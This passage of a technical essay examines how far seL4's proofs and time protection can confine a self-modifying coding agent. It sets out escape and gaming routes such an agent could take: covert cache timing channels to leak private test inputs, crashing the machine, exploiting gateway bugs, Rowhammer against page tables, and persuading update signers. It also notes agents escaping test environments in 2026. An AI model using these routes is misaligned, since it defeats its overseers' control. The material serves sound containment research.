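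The third rewrite discards the old program entirely. The agent uses its free memory to create ten threads, gives each a copy of its capabilities and loads a different program into each. The agent gains no power, although this rewrite looks the most like a gain because it makes many new objects and capabilities. The new objects occupy memory that already had the agent's label, and each copied capability refers to the same object as the original. One thread tries to send the gateway a capability inside a request, but the kernel does not transfer it because the request channel has no Grant right.

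The graph after all this is the one that the operator approved at the start, and there is still no arrow to the tests.

### Where the argument stops working

The operator might add the Grant right to the request channel so that the agent can share a memory buffer with the gateway. The graph is then no longer well formed for the agent, and neither theorem applies to the agent's steps. Sewell and colleagues explain that a sender with this right can place any capability it holds in the receiver's table and can later remove it. A capability to one of the scorer's threads would be worse, because the agent could overwrite that thread's registers and so control what the thread does next. The agent can safely create authority inside its own label, as it did in the third rewrite, but the proof no longer applies once that authority crosses to another label.

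If the initial list mistakenly gives the agent a writable mapping of the page that holds the private tests, seL4 will correctly let the agent overwrite them, and verifying the kernel will not find the mistake. The theorems remain true, but they do not apply to the graph the operator had in mind, because the starting state does not fit it. The graph that does fit has a Write arrow from the agent to the tests.

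The agent can do harm within its authority even if the configuration is correct. It can hide a security flaw in the code it writes for its users, waste its whole compute budget, or send the workspace to an approved address. It can also send the gateway a request that exploits a bug in the gateway's code. The integrity theorem allows this message and everything the gateway then does with its own authority, which includes access to the open network. The agent could therefore contact any address without violating integrity.

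This last problem is the most serious for an agent that improves itself. The theorem sets the same limit however capable the program is, but a more capable program can do more within that limit. An operator who was comfortable with the graph when the agent could barely write a working script might not be after a year of rewrites, even though the proof would be just as valid.

### Which versions have which proofs

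A proof about one version of seL4 does not cover the others. The project's list of May 2026, seL4's *Verified Configurations*, gives the properties proved for each combination of processor and features, and seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports two additions since then. Together they give this picture for late 2026:

| Version | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary correctness |
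|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 32-bit, one board (Sabre Lite) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Arm 32-bit with hypervisor mode | yes | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Arm 64-bit with hypervisor mode | yes | yes | yes, new in 2026 | not listed |
| RISC-V 64-bit | yes, except the fastpath | yes | yes | not listed |
| RISC-V 64-bit, mixed-criticality | yes, new in 2026 | not listed | not listed | not listed |
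| x86 64-bit | yes, without the fastpath | not listed | not listed | not listed |

Both additions came from Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the integrity and confidentiality theorems now apply to 64-bit Arm processors. The mixed-criticality version adds the limits on processor time that the coding agent's compute budget would need. Proofcraft has proved that this version's C code matches its specification on RISC-V and will now adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm. The Foundation has not announced an integrity proof for the mixed-criticality version, so an operator who wants a verified time limit has to give up the integrity theorem, which the argument about rewriting depends on.

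According to *Verified Configurations*, the proofs do not cover the IOMMU, the debugging and profiling interfaces, or the kernel's own start-up in any configuration. They also apply only to a single processor core. In 2014, Klein and colleagues mentioned an experimental multicore version and a formal argument that extended much of the correctness proof to it, but the 2026 list has no multicore configuration.

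The newest release, seL4 17.0.0, came out in the second half of 2026 and dealt largely with code that the proofs do not cover. The developers fixed faults in unverified versions of the kernel and audited the unproved parts of verified ones. Some of the changes affect security, and the Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. A "verified" kernel can therefore contain unproved code, and people are still finding problems in that code.

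The integrity theorem does not cover a typical AI server, which has many-core x86 processors and graphics processors that need an IOMMU to confine them. The coding agent's operator could get much closer to the conditions the theorem covers by running the agent's own code on one core of a 64-bit Arm machine and reaching the language model through the gateway, though builds and tests would be slower. The model would then run on someone else's hardware, outside the kernel's authority graph, and its replies would arrive like any other messages.

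## The assumptions under the proof and a program able to attack them

Even on a single core of a 64-bit Arm machine, seL4's theorems depend on facts about the machine that nobody has proved. Each theorem has the form

$$A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n \implies G,$$

where $G$ is the guarantee, such as that the agent cannot alter the private tests, and each $A_i$ is an assumption, such as that memory keeps the values the processor stores in it. The attacker's skill appears nowhere in this statement. If the agent does manage to alter the tests, at least one assumption was false, whether the agent is a clumsy script or a better programmer than anyone who worked on the kernel.

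A more capable agent can therefore break the guarantee only through the assumptions. Let $P_c$ be the probability of an event when an agent of capability $c$ is attacking. Then

$$P_c(\text{not } G) \;\le\; \sum_i P_c(\text{not } A_i).$$

The terms on the right grow with $c$, because a better attacker is more likely to find an assumption that is already false or to make a true one false. In an unproved kernel, the correctness of every line is one of those terms. In the 2009 version of seL4, an attacker had only about 1,800 unproved lines to search, plus the hardware.

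Toby Murray, the lead author of seL4's confidentiality proof, and Paul van Oorschot examined this trade in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (2018). They asked what a proof is worth to the software's users, and pointed out that its assumptions restrict how those users may deploy the software. For example, if an operator turns on device interrupts to speed up the network, the confidentiality theorem no longer applies, and nothing on the machine will indicate this. Murray and van Oorschot also argued that users should weigh a side effect of proofs, which is that developers change the software to make it provable.

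### What the proofs take for granted

According to an older version of seL4's list of known caveats, the correctness proof does not cover machine code, the compiler, the linker, boot code, or the management of caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). The binary check removes the compiler and linker from that list, but only on the one board where the developers have completed it. The proofs also do not cover devices or additional processor cores.

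| Assumption | What has to be true | What its failure could do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor and memory behave as their manuals describe | Change a page table so that the agent can reach the core |
| Assembly code | The routines that enter the kernel and switch threads are correct | Carry part of one thread's state into another |
| Boot code | The kernel starts in the state where the proof begins | Give the agent access before any check runs |
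| Cache and TLB maintenance | The kernel's clean-up operations work and never fail | Let the agent keep access that the kernel withdrew |
| Devices | No device writes outside its assigned memory | Overwrite the core from a network card |
| Single core | No other processor runs the same kernel at the same time | Let two kernel calls interfere with each other |

The agent can attack some of these assumptions more easily than others. Boot code runs before the agent does, so the agent can exploit a mistake there but cannot normally cause one. The number of cores is a setting that the operator can check. Operators who need more cores can run a separate copy of seL4 on each, with its own share of memory, though the copies still share hardware such as the interrupt controller. The hardware, the assembly routines and cache maintenance are more exposed because the agent exercises them whenever it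 runs.

The starting state of the user programs also needs attention. Of the configurations the seL4 project lists as verified, only the 32-bit Sabre Lite board has a proof of user-level system initialisation. Proofcraft (2026) lists that proof as started but unfinished for 64-bit Arm.

### The flaws of 2026

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (22 July 2026) describes three security flaws, two of which affected verified configurations. The table lists them with two earlier flaws, from the Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) and *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025).

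| Date of fix | Flaw | Worst effect | Affected configurations | Why no proof excluded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Null pointer when delivering an interrupt to a virtual processor | Crash | Arm, multicore with hypervisor mode | Unverified configuration |
| November 2025 | Incorrect records of virtual processors | Crash | x86 with virtualization | Unverified configuration |
| July 2026 | Cache maintenance on memory that is no longer mapped | Crash | 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode, including verified versions | Assumed operation |
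| July 2026 | Kernel jumps to an address that a user program supplies | Attacker's code runs with kernel privileges | x86 64-bit with 64-bit guests | Unverified configuration |
| July 2026 | Kernel does not switch one register correctly between threads | Limited corruption of that register | Arm with hypervisor mode, including verified versions | Assumed operation |

The cache flaw is the most instructive. A process with a capability for a block of memory can have seL4 clean the cached copy of that block. The capability could still record an address after the kernel had removed the page table that made the address valid. The kernel didn't check for this, so cleaning at that address made the processor fault in kernel code and crashed the whole system. The correctness theorem rules out crashes only by assuming that cache maintenance works, an assumption that failed here. Every earlier version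 was affected, including the one for the Sabre Lite board, which has the most complete set of proofs.

Microkit and CAmkES, two frameworks for assembling fixed seL4 systems, do not give components the capabilities needed to cause this crash, but a component with its own free memory could obtain them. The coding agent had such memory in its third rewrite, when it created ten threads, so it could have stopped the machine.

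A crash might help a version that is about to fail, even though it gives the agent no access to the private tests. The core should therefore treat any version without a recorded score as rejected, so that the agent gains nothing by crashing the machine.

A message on the seL4 mailing list describes an earlier flaw of the same kind, in which a program asked the kernel to discard cached data for a read-only page. The kernel allowed the request, but the hardware did not, and the kernel halted. Errors got in even though the people who stated the assumption knew that cache maintenance was unproved.

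The register flaw let a write by one thread change a value that another thread was about to read. It affected only threads at the privilege level where guest operating systems run, and only with precise timing, so the Foundation rates it as medium severity. The flaw had been present on 64-bit Arm since version 9.0.0, in 2018, and was still there when Proofcraft completed the integrity proof for that platform in 2025. The proof is valid because it assumes that context switching restores each thread's registers correctly, but for more than a year the kernel's integrity was listed as "proved" while one thread could corrupt another's register.

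The x86 flaw was much worse. It let a malicious program that managed a virtual machine, working with the guest inside it, run any code with the kernel's privileges. No proof covered that configuration, although it is the one in the table that most resembles a commercial AI server.

Version 17.0.0 followed later in the year, after the audit of unproved code, to which Anthropic contributed. The seL4 Foundation says this work strengthened the parts of the kernel that the proofs make no guarantees about. By that description, none of the issues contradicted a proved property, and neither did any of the three in July.

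This pattern supports the idea that attackers of a verified kernel have to work on its assumptions, but less strongly than it appears to, because auditors who trust the proofs concentrate on the unproved code and so will find most of the bugs there. A better test would be a long, well-funded search for errors in the proved code by people who expected to find some.

Extending the proofs also uncovers faults. According to the July release notes, a number of the problems fixed in that release came to light through the proofs of the mixed-criticality version, which are finished for RISC-V and still under way for 64-bit Arm. The same release works around an error in GCC 14.2, which mistranslated the call that a RISC-V thread uses to give up its turn. seL4 has no binary proof for RISC-V, so users on that architecture have to trust the compiler.

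### What AI systems can already find

The terms $P_c(\text{not } A_i)$ matter more now that finding flaws in system software no longer takes scarce experts. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how a Microsoft team used AI to search the Linux kernel for flaws. The work led to 59 reports, 33 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue and 38 fixes that the kernel's maintainers accepted. For eight of the flaws, the team demonstrated an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

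Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2 percent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, some without outside review, and knew of fixes for 629 flaws. Human review limits how quickly Anthropic can report flaws, and the gap between reports and fixes suggests that maintainers are also struggling to keep up.

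The published entries include Firecracker, a small virtual machine monitor that cloud services use to isolate customers' code, and runc, which starts containers on many servers. An agent developer might well choose either as a boundary. The Firecracker flaw could let a guest make the host access memory out of bounds. seL4 is not among the published entries, but its absence means little because many reports stay private until a disclosure period ends.

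In 2026, AI agents at more than one company reached systems outside their test environments, and apparently none of those environments used formally verified isolation.

These searches used source code that anyone can read. Since seL4 is open source, the coding agent could also read its own kernel's code and use its compute budget to study the 1,800 or so unproved lines. Hiding the source would not help much, because a capable agent can also learn from published manuals and release notes. The operator is better off running the same search first, with a model at least as capable as the agent.

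### When hardware breaks its own specification

Dynamic memory, the kind in nearly all computers, stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Reading one row very often between refreshes can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows enough to change their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

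In 2015, Seaborn and Dullien turned the effect into an attack on Linux in *Exploiting the DRAM rowhammer bug to gain kernel privileges*. An ordinary program changed bits in page table entries and so gained access to memory the kernel had never given it.

Access control cannot stop this attack by refusing requests, because the agent makes only permitted accesses to its own memory. In seL4's model, reading a block of memory changes nothing, and writing to one block leaves the others unchanged. Every step of the integrity proof relies on these assumptions. If physical memory behaves differently, one flipped bit in the agent's page table might redirect an entry to the core's data.

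Manufacturers have added defences, such as circuits that refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows. Frigo and colleagues (2020), in *TRRespass*, still produced errors on 13 of 42 newer modules. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit faults and makes attacks harder, but does not rule them out. The weak cells differ from module to module, so an agent has an advantage if it stays on one machine for months and keeps notes in its workspace. An operator can remove that advantage by moving the agent between machines or, better, by keeping the core's memory in a separate machine.

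A processor's design can also violate its specification. On chips with the Meltdown flaw, disclosed in 2018, a program could briefly compute with kernel memory that its page table barred it from reading. The processor later abandoned the instruction, but traces in the cache could reveal the value. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) added a defence for 64-bit x86. While user programs run, it keeps the kernel out of the page table, except for a small region needed to enter and leave the kernel. Builders can turn the defence off for processors without the flaw.

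Until researchers discovered Meltdown, relying on the permission bits looked like one of the safest assumptions on the list. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the next discovery of this kind, and a program could make it instead of a person.

### Timing channels

A timing channel leaks information through how long operations take. The confidentiality theorem's guarantee covers registers and memory but not elapsed time, so for the most part these channels fall outside the guarantee without making any of the theorem's assumptions false.

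Caches are the standard example. They hold recently used data close to the processor, and a program can tell whether its own data is still there by how long a read takes. Suppose the scorer reads the expected answers and the agent then runs on the same core. The scorer's reads have pushed some of the agent's data out of the cache, and which data depends on the addresses the scorer used. If those addresses depend on the answers, the agent can learn something about them by timing its own reads.

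The agent has a better opportunity when it controls both the sending and receiving processes. While the core scores a new version, a process running the agent's code has access to the test inputs. That process could signal a one by using the cache heavily and a zero by using it lightly, while another of the agent's processes measures the delays. At an assumed rate of 100 bits a second, the pair could transfer 45 kilobytes in an hour, enough for several hundred short test inputs. Careful programming of the scorer cannot prevent this, because the agent's own code leaks the inputs. A self-modifying agent can also rewrite both processes until the signal is reliable.

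Stopping the agent's other processes during a test removes most of the channel. The test process can still leave a pattern in the cache for whatever runs next, or encode a few bits in its finishing time.

### Time protection and its hardware

Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019), in *Time Protection*, proposed that operating systems should control these channels as they control access to memory, and built a prototype in seL4. The kernel separates partitions in three main ways.

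1. It partitions the shared caches. A block's physical address determines which part of a cache can hold it, so the kernel can give each partition blocks that use different parts. A 1-megabyte cache with 16 places for each position and 4-kilobyte blocks has $2^{20}/(16 \times 2^{12}) = 16$ such parts. Each partition also gets its own copy of most of the kernel, because the kernel's own code leaves traces in a cache.
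2. It flushes the state inside the core, such as the small first-level caches, the TLB and the records that the processor uses to predict branches. These are too small to divide, and the partitions take turns using them.
3. It pads the switching time. Flushing takes longer if the previous partition has changed a lot of cached data, so the duration is itself a signal. If the flush takes time $d$ and can never take more than $W$, the kernel waits a further $W-d$ before the next partition starts. The next partition then always starts at the same moment.

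All three reduce performance. An agent that gets half of the cache parts also gets only half of the memory, and every switch takes as long as the slowest one. Interrupts also need partitioning, since an interrupt meant for one partition could otherwise delay another at a time that reveals information.

The second step needs hardware that can reset everything inside the core. Ge and colleagues found that the processors they tested had no complete way to do this. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Microarchitectural Timing Channels and their Prevention on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core*, added a single flush instruction to a simple processor. The instruction closed all five channels they evaluated, with negligible extra circuitry, whereas flushing by software alone had been slow and incomplete. It does not prevent contention on the connection between the cores and memory, so programs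 from different partitions should not run at the same time on different cores unless the hardware can divide that connection's bandwidth.

The proof of time protection is well behind the prototype. Sison, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, used a proof assistant to prove a suitable security property for a general model of an operating system. They showed that whatever determines the timing seen by one partition does not depend on another partition's secrets, so they did not have to predict how many cycles each instruction takes. The researchers have also worked on connecting this to seL4's existing confidentiality proof, but seL4's list of verified configurations does not show time protection as proved for any of them. Even a finished proof would assume that the flush instruction clears everything, including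 structures that the manufacturer has not documented.

### People who can change the core

Anderson counted alteration by hand as tampering, so the assumptions must cover the people who can replace the core. They include the operator, anyone who holds a signing key, the cloud company's technicians and the developers who release new versions of the kernel. On bestpractices.dev, a site where open-source projects certify their own practices, one criterion requires a project to be able to release software within a week of losing any one person. For this criterion, seL4's entry cites its technical steering committee. The requirement is sensible for maintenance, but it means several people must be able to change the kernel. An operator can require two signatures on each update, which protects against one dishonest or careless person. This helps less against a capable agent that writes a persuasive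 case for a harmful update, because both signers may read the same case and believe it.

### Turning assumptions into theorems

One reply is that these assumptions could be proved, but nobody has done so yet. The AI-written proof of xv6, MIT's teaching kernel, is good evidence for this. The proof is about the binary running on a model of the machine, so it covers boot code, assembly and the kernel's access to devices, and it allows for several cores. One of the bugs it exposed was a failure to clear cached instructions, which is the sort of operation that seL4's proofs assume to be correct. A similar proof for seL4 would probably have caught the July crash if its model of the processor had included the fault.

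That condition matters because each theorem about a lower layer depends on a description of the layer beneath it. The xv6 proof does not assume that the assembly is correct, but it does assume that its model of the processor matches the real one. Engineers could prove that the processor's design satisfies the model, but they would then have to assume that the factory built the design correctly. Eventually people have to test a physical object, and tests can find a mismatch but cannot rule one out.

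The xv6 theorem also leaves out much of what the coding agent could attack. It restricts what the system may print but doesn't guarantee that processes can't leak information to each other. The processor model covers the results of instructions but not their timing, so it excludes timing channels. The modeled memory is immune to Rowhammer. The device models are adequate for the simple devices xv6 uses but far from adequate for a modern graphics processor.

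Some assumptions are easier to remove than to prove. The operator could use three machines: one for the agent, one for test runs and one for the core, which holds the expected answers. The test machine would have no connection to the agent's machine, and the core would restart it from a clean image after each run and release scores only at fixed times. The agent could not then use Rowhammer against the core's memory or share a cache with the scorer, whatever undocumented behaviour the processors have. This setup adds assumptions about the core machine's network card, its driver and the program that reads the test machine's replies, but a simple message format makes that program small enough to verify.

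## What a small core can decide

Even if every assumption about the hardware holds and the trusted core enforces its policy without error, somebody still has to supply the policy, because, as Anderson conceded, the mechanism contains programs but is not a model of secure computing. His panel wanted builders to start with such a model, which would state precisely how people will use the system, what threatens it and who may do what. A different use or threat would call for a different model.

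The Air Force could state its policy fairly easily because people had already made the hard judgements. Whoever classified a document had decided how much harm its disclosure would do, and whoever cleared an officer had decided how far to trust him. The computer only had to compare the two levels. Nobody has put labels like these on a coding agent's messages or on new versions of the agent. For the core to treat good messages and versions differently from bad ones, something has to judge them while the agent is running.

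### Writes, messages and new versions

An operator might want the core to make three kinds of decision, listed here from easiest to hardest.

| Decision | What the answer depends on | Deciding code | Can anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May this write reach this object? | The process, the object and the right | A table lookup | Yes, as in seL4 |
| May this message leave? | The destination, the content and where the content came from | A lookup for the destination, far more code for the content | The destination check, but not a judgement of the content |
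| Is this new version of the agent acceptable? | How the version will behave on future tasks | A few lines to compare test scores, or a language model to judge quality | The comparison, but not the judgement |

The write check needs little information because it ignores what the agent is writing and why. In seL4, the lookup that performs this check is a small part of an already small kernel.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a violation. They are all safety properties, which say that some bad thing never happens. Basin et al. (2012) summarize the two conditions: the sequence of actions in a run must be enough to show whether the run complies, and a run that complies must have complied at every earlier point. "The agent never writes to the log" meets both conditions. In symbols,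 there has to be a test $\hat{p}$ on single runs such that a program with the set of possible runs $\Pi$ complies exactly when

$$\forall \sigma \in \Pi:\ \hat{p}(\sigma).$$

Secrecy does not have this form, because finding a leak requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret, as in seL4's confidentiality theorem. A monitor that checks a single run can enforce secrecy only through a stricter rule, such as forbidding any process to send anything once it has read the secret.

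To check a message's content, the core would have to decrypt the message, unpack it and parse its format. People could verify the code for those steps with enough effort. But the core would also have to recognize, for example, the operator's source code in any encoding the agent might invent, and nobody can write a complete specification for that.

The same problem is worse when the core must decide whether to accept a new version. The core can compare two test scores, but the operator wants to know whether the version will do better on tasks nobody has set yet. A more thorough judge could read the version's source and samples of its work, but in practice that judge would be a language model with billions of weights.

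### Coarse rules or unverifiable judgement

The designer must therefore choose between a core small enough to verify, which applies coarse rules, and one that judges meaning, which has to include a learned model that nobody can verify. The model's size is part of the difficulty. A proof of correctness also needs a precise statement of the right answer for every input, and people use learned models mostly where they cannot write one.

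*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) shows that verifiable rules can be less coarse than this suggests. In its design, the agent attaches to each tool call a proof that the call respects the agreed constraints in every case that a model of the tool allows. The call goes ahead only if a small checker finds the proof valid. An ordinary policy engine has to work out each answer itself, so its rules must be simple enough to decide on the spot. Here the agent has to find the proof, so a constraint can be any precise statement, even one that no program can decide in general.

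The constraint still has to be precise. In one example, a travel contract limits spending to €2,000 and allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. No formula defines a good hotel, so the parties choose a model and a prompt in advance and agree to treat the model's ratings as the truth. A valid proof then guarantees that the model gave the hotel at least 7, but the hotel could have written its description to get a high rating. Ciliberto and colleagues also point out that a contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, so the agent could deliver a useless trip and still prove that it had met every term.

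### Typed requests, labels and delay

Another approach is to restrict what the agent can express by having it submit typed requests, which are forms with fixed fields. In *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, an agent that wants to make a payment fills in fields such as the amount and recipient. A separate program checks the fields and issues a token tied to a hash of that exact form, so the agent can't change the recipient after approval. The token also expires and works only once, so the agent can't use it to pay twice.

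The paper used a prototype to compare three designs on 36 scripted attacks and eight legitimate requests. A design that let the agent act directly accepted all 36 attacks, one that checked requests without binding each approval to its request accepted 20, and the full design accepted none. All three accepted every legitimate request. These results show little more than that the mechanism works as designed, because the test used no live language model and each attack targeted a check that was either present or absent.

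The coding agent's gateway could use typed requests too. Suppose it accepts only requests to download one of 1,000 listed packages. Apart from its timing, each request then carries at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits of the agent's choosing. Sending out a 1-megabyte workspace would take more than 800,000 requests, which a daily limit would make impractical. The agent would lose any use of the network that doesn't fit a request type, such as asking a question on a forum. A correctly formed request can also be a bad one. *From Intent to Execution Grant*, which binds approvals to exact actions in a similar way, states that such binding does not establish that the request reflects what a person wanted or that the evidence for it is true.

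Information-flow labels record where data came from and how sensitive it is. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result is labeled untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and as secret as the more secret of the two. This rule is small and easy to verify, but it works badly for a language model, which mixes everything it reads. To be safe, a monitor would have to give each output the combined labels of everything the agent had read so far. *Kairos* says that, after the agent's first untrusted read, this would leave nearly every effect for someone else to decide.

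*Kairos* instead compares the values in an outgoing effect with those the agent received earlier, ignoring capitalization and spaces. This can catch an agent that a malicious web page has misled, but an agent can deliberately hide where a value came from by encoding it first. *Kairos* makes no claim about authorization for an agent that does this. Labels work much better on whole processes, as in seL4's authority graph, because the kernel does not need to follow data inside a process.

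Holding an effect for later review, as *Kairos* also does, gives the reviewer more evidence, but a person or a model still has to decide. In *Kairos*'s tests on AgentDojo without attacks, the written policy released 83 percent of effects by itself. If the coding agent produced 10,000 effects a day and the policy released the same share, a reviewer would still have to consider 1,700. Delay also disrupts work that depends on the held effect. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, success under attack was 90 percent of its usual level for tasks that continued past one held effect, and 62 percent for tasks that continued past two or more. New versions of the agent pose a further problem because they can behave well throughout a trial period and then change.

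### A judge that can only refuse

A learned judge is much less dangerous if it can block actions but cannot permit anything the core would refuse. Let $c(h,a)$ be true when the core allows action $a$ after history $h$, and let $\ell(h,a)$ be true when the learned judge allows it. The system performs the action only if

$$c(h,a) \wedge \ell(h,a).$$

The core has allowed every action that appears in a run of this combined system. The same actions could therefore have occurred under the core alone, with an agent that never made the refused requests. In terms of the actions performed,

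$$\mathrm{Runs}(c \wedge \ell) \subseteq \mathrm{Runs}(c).$$

If no run on the right contains a forbidden event, no run on the left does either. The core's safety guarantees therefore hold even if the judge is wrong or the agent has learned to manipulate it, so nobody has to verify the judge. *From Intent to Execution Grant* applies the same logic to written rules, allowing an operational policy to add conditions to the root policy but not to weaken it.

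The argument assumes that the judge only returns verdicts, so the judge should run in its own process without tools, and the core should treat a crash or an unreadable answer as a refusal. Secrecy also requires that the judge use only information the agent is allowed to have. A judge that can read the private tests may reveal something about them through its refusals. With this restriction, the agent could have worked out the verdicts for itself, so, timing aside, the core and judge together are equivalent to the core with a more cautious agent. The core's guarantees already cover that case because they hold for every agent.

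The arrangement costs some legitimate work. Suppose the judge wrongly refuses a fraction $f$ of legitimate actions, each independently of the others. A task of $n$ actions then finishes without an interruption with probability

$$(1-f)^n.$$

For a task of 100 actions, that is about 37 percent if $f$ is 1 percent and 90 percent if $f$ is 0.1 percent. Actual losses should be smaller, because an agent can often find another way to do the job.

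The judge can also miss harmful requests, which limits how much protection it adds. If it misses one in a hundred, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. When an attacker used a language model to rewrite its instructions over six rounds, 8.8 percent of attacks on *Kairos* succeeded, compared with 52.4 percent on an agent without defences. The measured reduction is large, but a more persistent attacker might do better.

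In the AgentDojo runs without attacks, the judge in *Kairos* wrongly refused only one effect. But its job is to release effects that the policy could not approve. It cannot override an explicit prohibition, so any guarantee that rests on prohibitions still holds, although the tested policies contained no prohibitions. It can, however, make exceptions to the stricter rule that trusted sources must supply the values controlling each effect. Enforcing that rule without exceptions halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, so operators have a strong incentive to let a judge relax it, which makes the guarantee depend on the judge.

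### Why no gate recognizes every improvement

A better judge might seem able to decide at least which new versions are improvements. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a limit for any fully automatic gate. They treat agents as programs. The gate $V(p,q)$ is itself a program that always finishes, and it returns 1 if candidate $q$ should replace the current agent $p$ and 0 if not. The true score $J$ may be impossible to compute. A gate is sound if it never accepts a non-improvement, and complete if it never rejects an improvement:

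$$V(p,q)=1 \Rightarrow J(q)>J(p), \qquad J(q)>J(p) \Rightarrow V(p,q)=1.$$

The theorem shows that no gate is both sound and complete for all programs. It holds even for a very simple score, in which $J(p)=1$ if program $p$, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and $J(p)=0$ otherwise.

The proof constructs a candidate that defeats a given gate. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so that $J(p)=0$. The candidate $q$ works as follows:

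1. It runs the gate on $p$ and on its own code, to find out whether the gate would accept $q$.
2. If the gate accepts, $q$ outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, $q$ outputs 1.

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program like $q$ can refer to its own code.

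Moser and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, that a search procedure return some improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one. No procedure can meet this requirement either, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Randomness does not help, because a program could simulate every sequence of coin flips and turn a random gate with a small enough error rate into a perfect one. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, but the person may still be wrong.

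### Time limits and a misleading score

The impossibility disappears if the core limits the time for generating each proposal, considers at most $B$ candidates, and runs each one for at most $T$ steps. If the score counts only what a program achieves within $T$ steps, the core can find any improvement among the candidates by running them all.

The self-referential candidate fails because it has to run the gate, and the gate has to run the candidate. If the candidate finished within the limit, after $t$ steps, those steps would have to include the gate's simulation of all $t$ steps plus the gate's other work, which is impossible. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

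The coding agent's core already has time limits, so the theorem has little direct effect on it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. An operator also doesn't need completeness, since rejecting some good versions only slows progress. A gate that requires a proof of improvement, like the Gödel machine's, is sound but misses infinitely many improvements.

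Time limits create a more practical problem. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time and the true score falls. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit (measured score) | Solved too late to count | Never solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
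| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the agent faster at one task but unable to solve another that it used to solve slowly. This can happen without self-reference or a hostile agent, even if the gate judges the measured score correctly every time. A coding agent, for example, could gradually abandon slow, careful methods that earn no credit on its timed tests. Occasional retesting with a much longer time limit would reveal the loss, but nobody knows how fast scores under the two limits could diverge if the agent adapted to the retesting schedule.

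### Where effects reach and whether they are good

The write check avoids these difficulties because it requires no predictions about a new version. An access policy can therefore limit what a self-modifying program can affect, even when nobody can tell what the program will do next.

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether a small kernel could guarantee properties other than security. He concluded that it can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain "faults of commission", in which the system does something forbidden. Such a guarantee cannot make the coding agent repair a bug when asked. It also cannot ensure that permitted effects are good, because a careful repair and a hidden back door can both be writes to the same file by the same process.

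An operator can still reduce the harm from bad work by limiting what the agent can reach. If the agent can write only to its workspace, and a person has to approve anything sent from there to a customer, a poor version wastes some of the compute budget and some of the reviewer's time. If the agent can publish directly, any back door in that version reaches customers.

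## Self-modifying agents built around a fixed core

To limit what an agent can reach, a developer has to keep some part of the system that the agent cannot change. In 2025 and 2026, several groups built self-modifying agents with such a fixed part. The six systems described below differ widely in how much the agent may rewrite, what protects the rest, and who approves a new version.

### What each agent may rewrite

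*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code but replaces the proof of improvement with a benchmark score. The system starts with one coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round, a fixed program picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The language model, the upkeep of the archive and the rule for picking agents stay the same.

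In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) let an agent edit almost all of the software around its language model, including its tools, its prompts and the code that organizes reviews of its changes. A launcher and a supervisor outside the editable software start the agent and can stop it. The longest-running public copy, Hope, has communicated with people by chat, voice and email since February 2026. They suggest changes to its code, and Hope decides which to attempt.

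*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) divides an agent for research problems into an editable "genome" and a fixed "kernel". The genome contains prompts, tools, skills and lessons from earlier runs. The kernel is an ordinary program, not an operating system kernel. It contains everything the agent could otherwise edit to change its own grade, such as the scorers, the hidden tests and the rules for accepting edits.

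*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that prove theorems in the Lean proof assistant. An agent may rewrite its proof methods, prompts, tools and the code that plans its next rewrite. A fixed runtime checks the proofs, keeps the scores and manages the set of problems.

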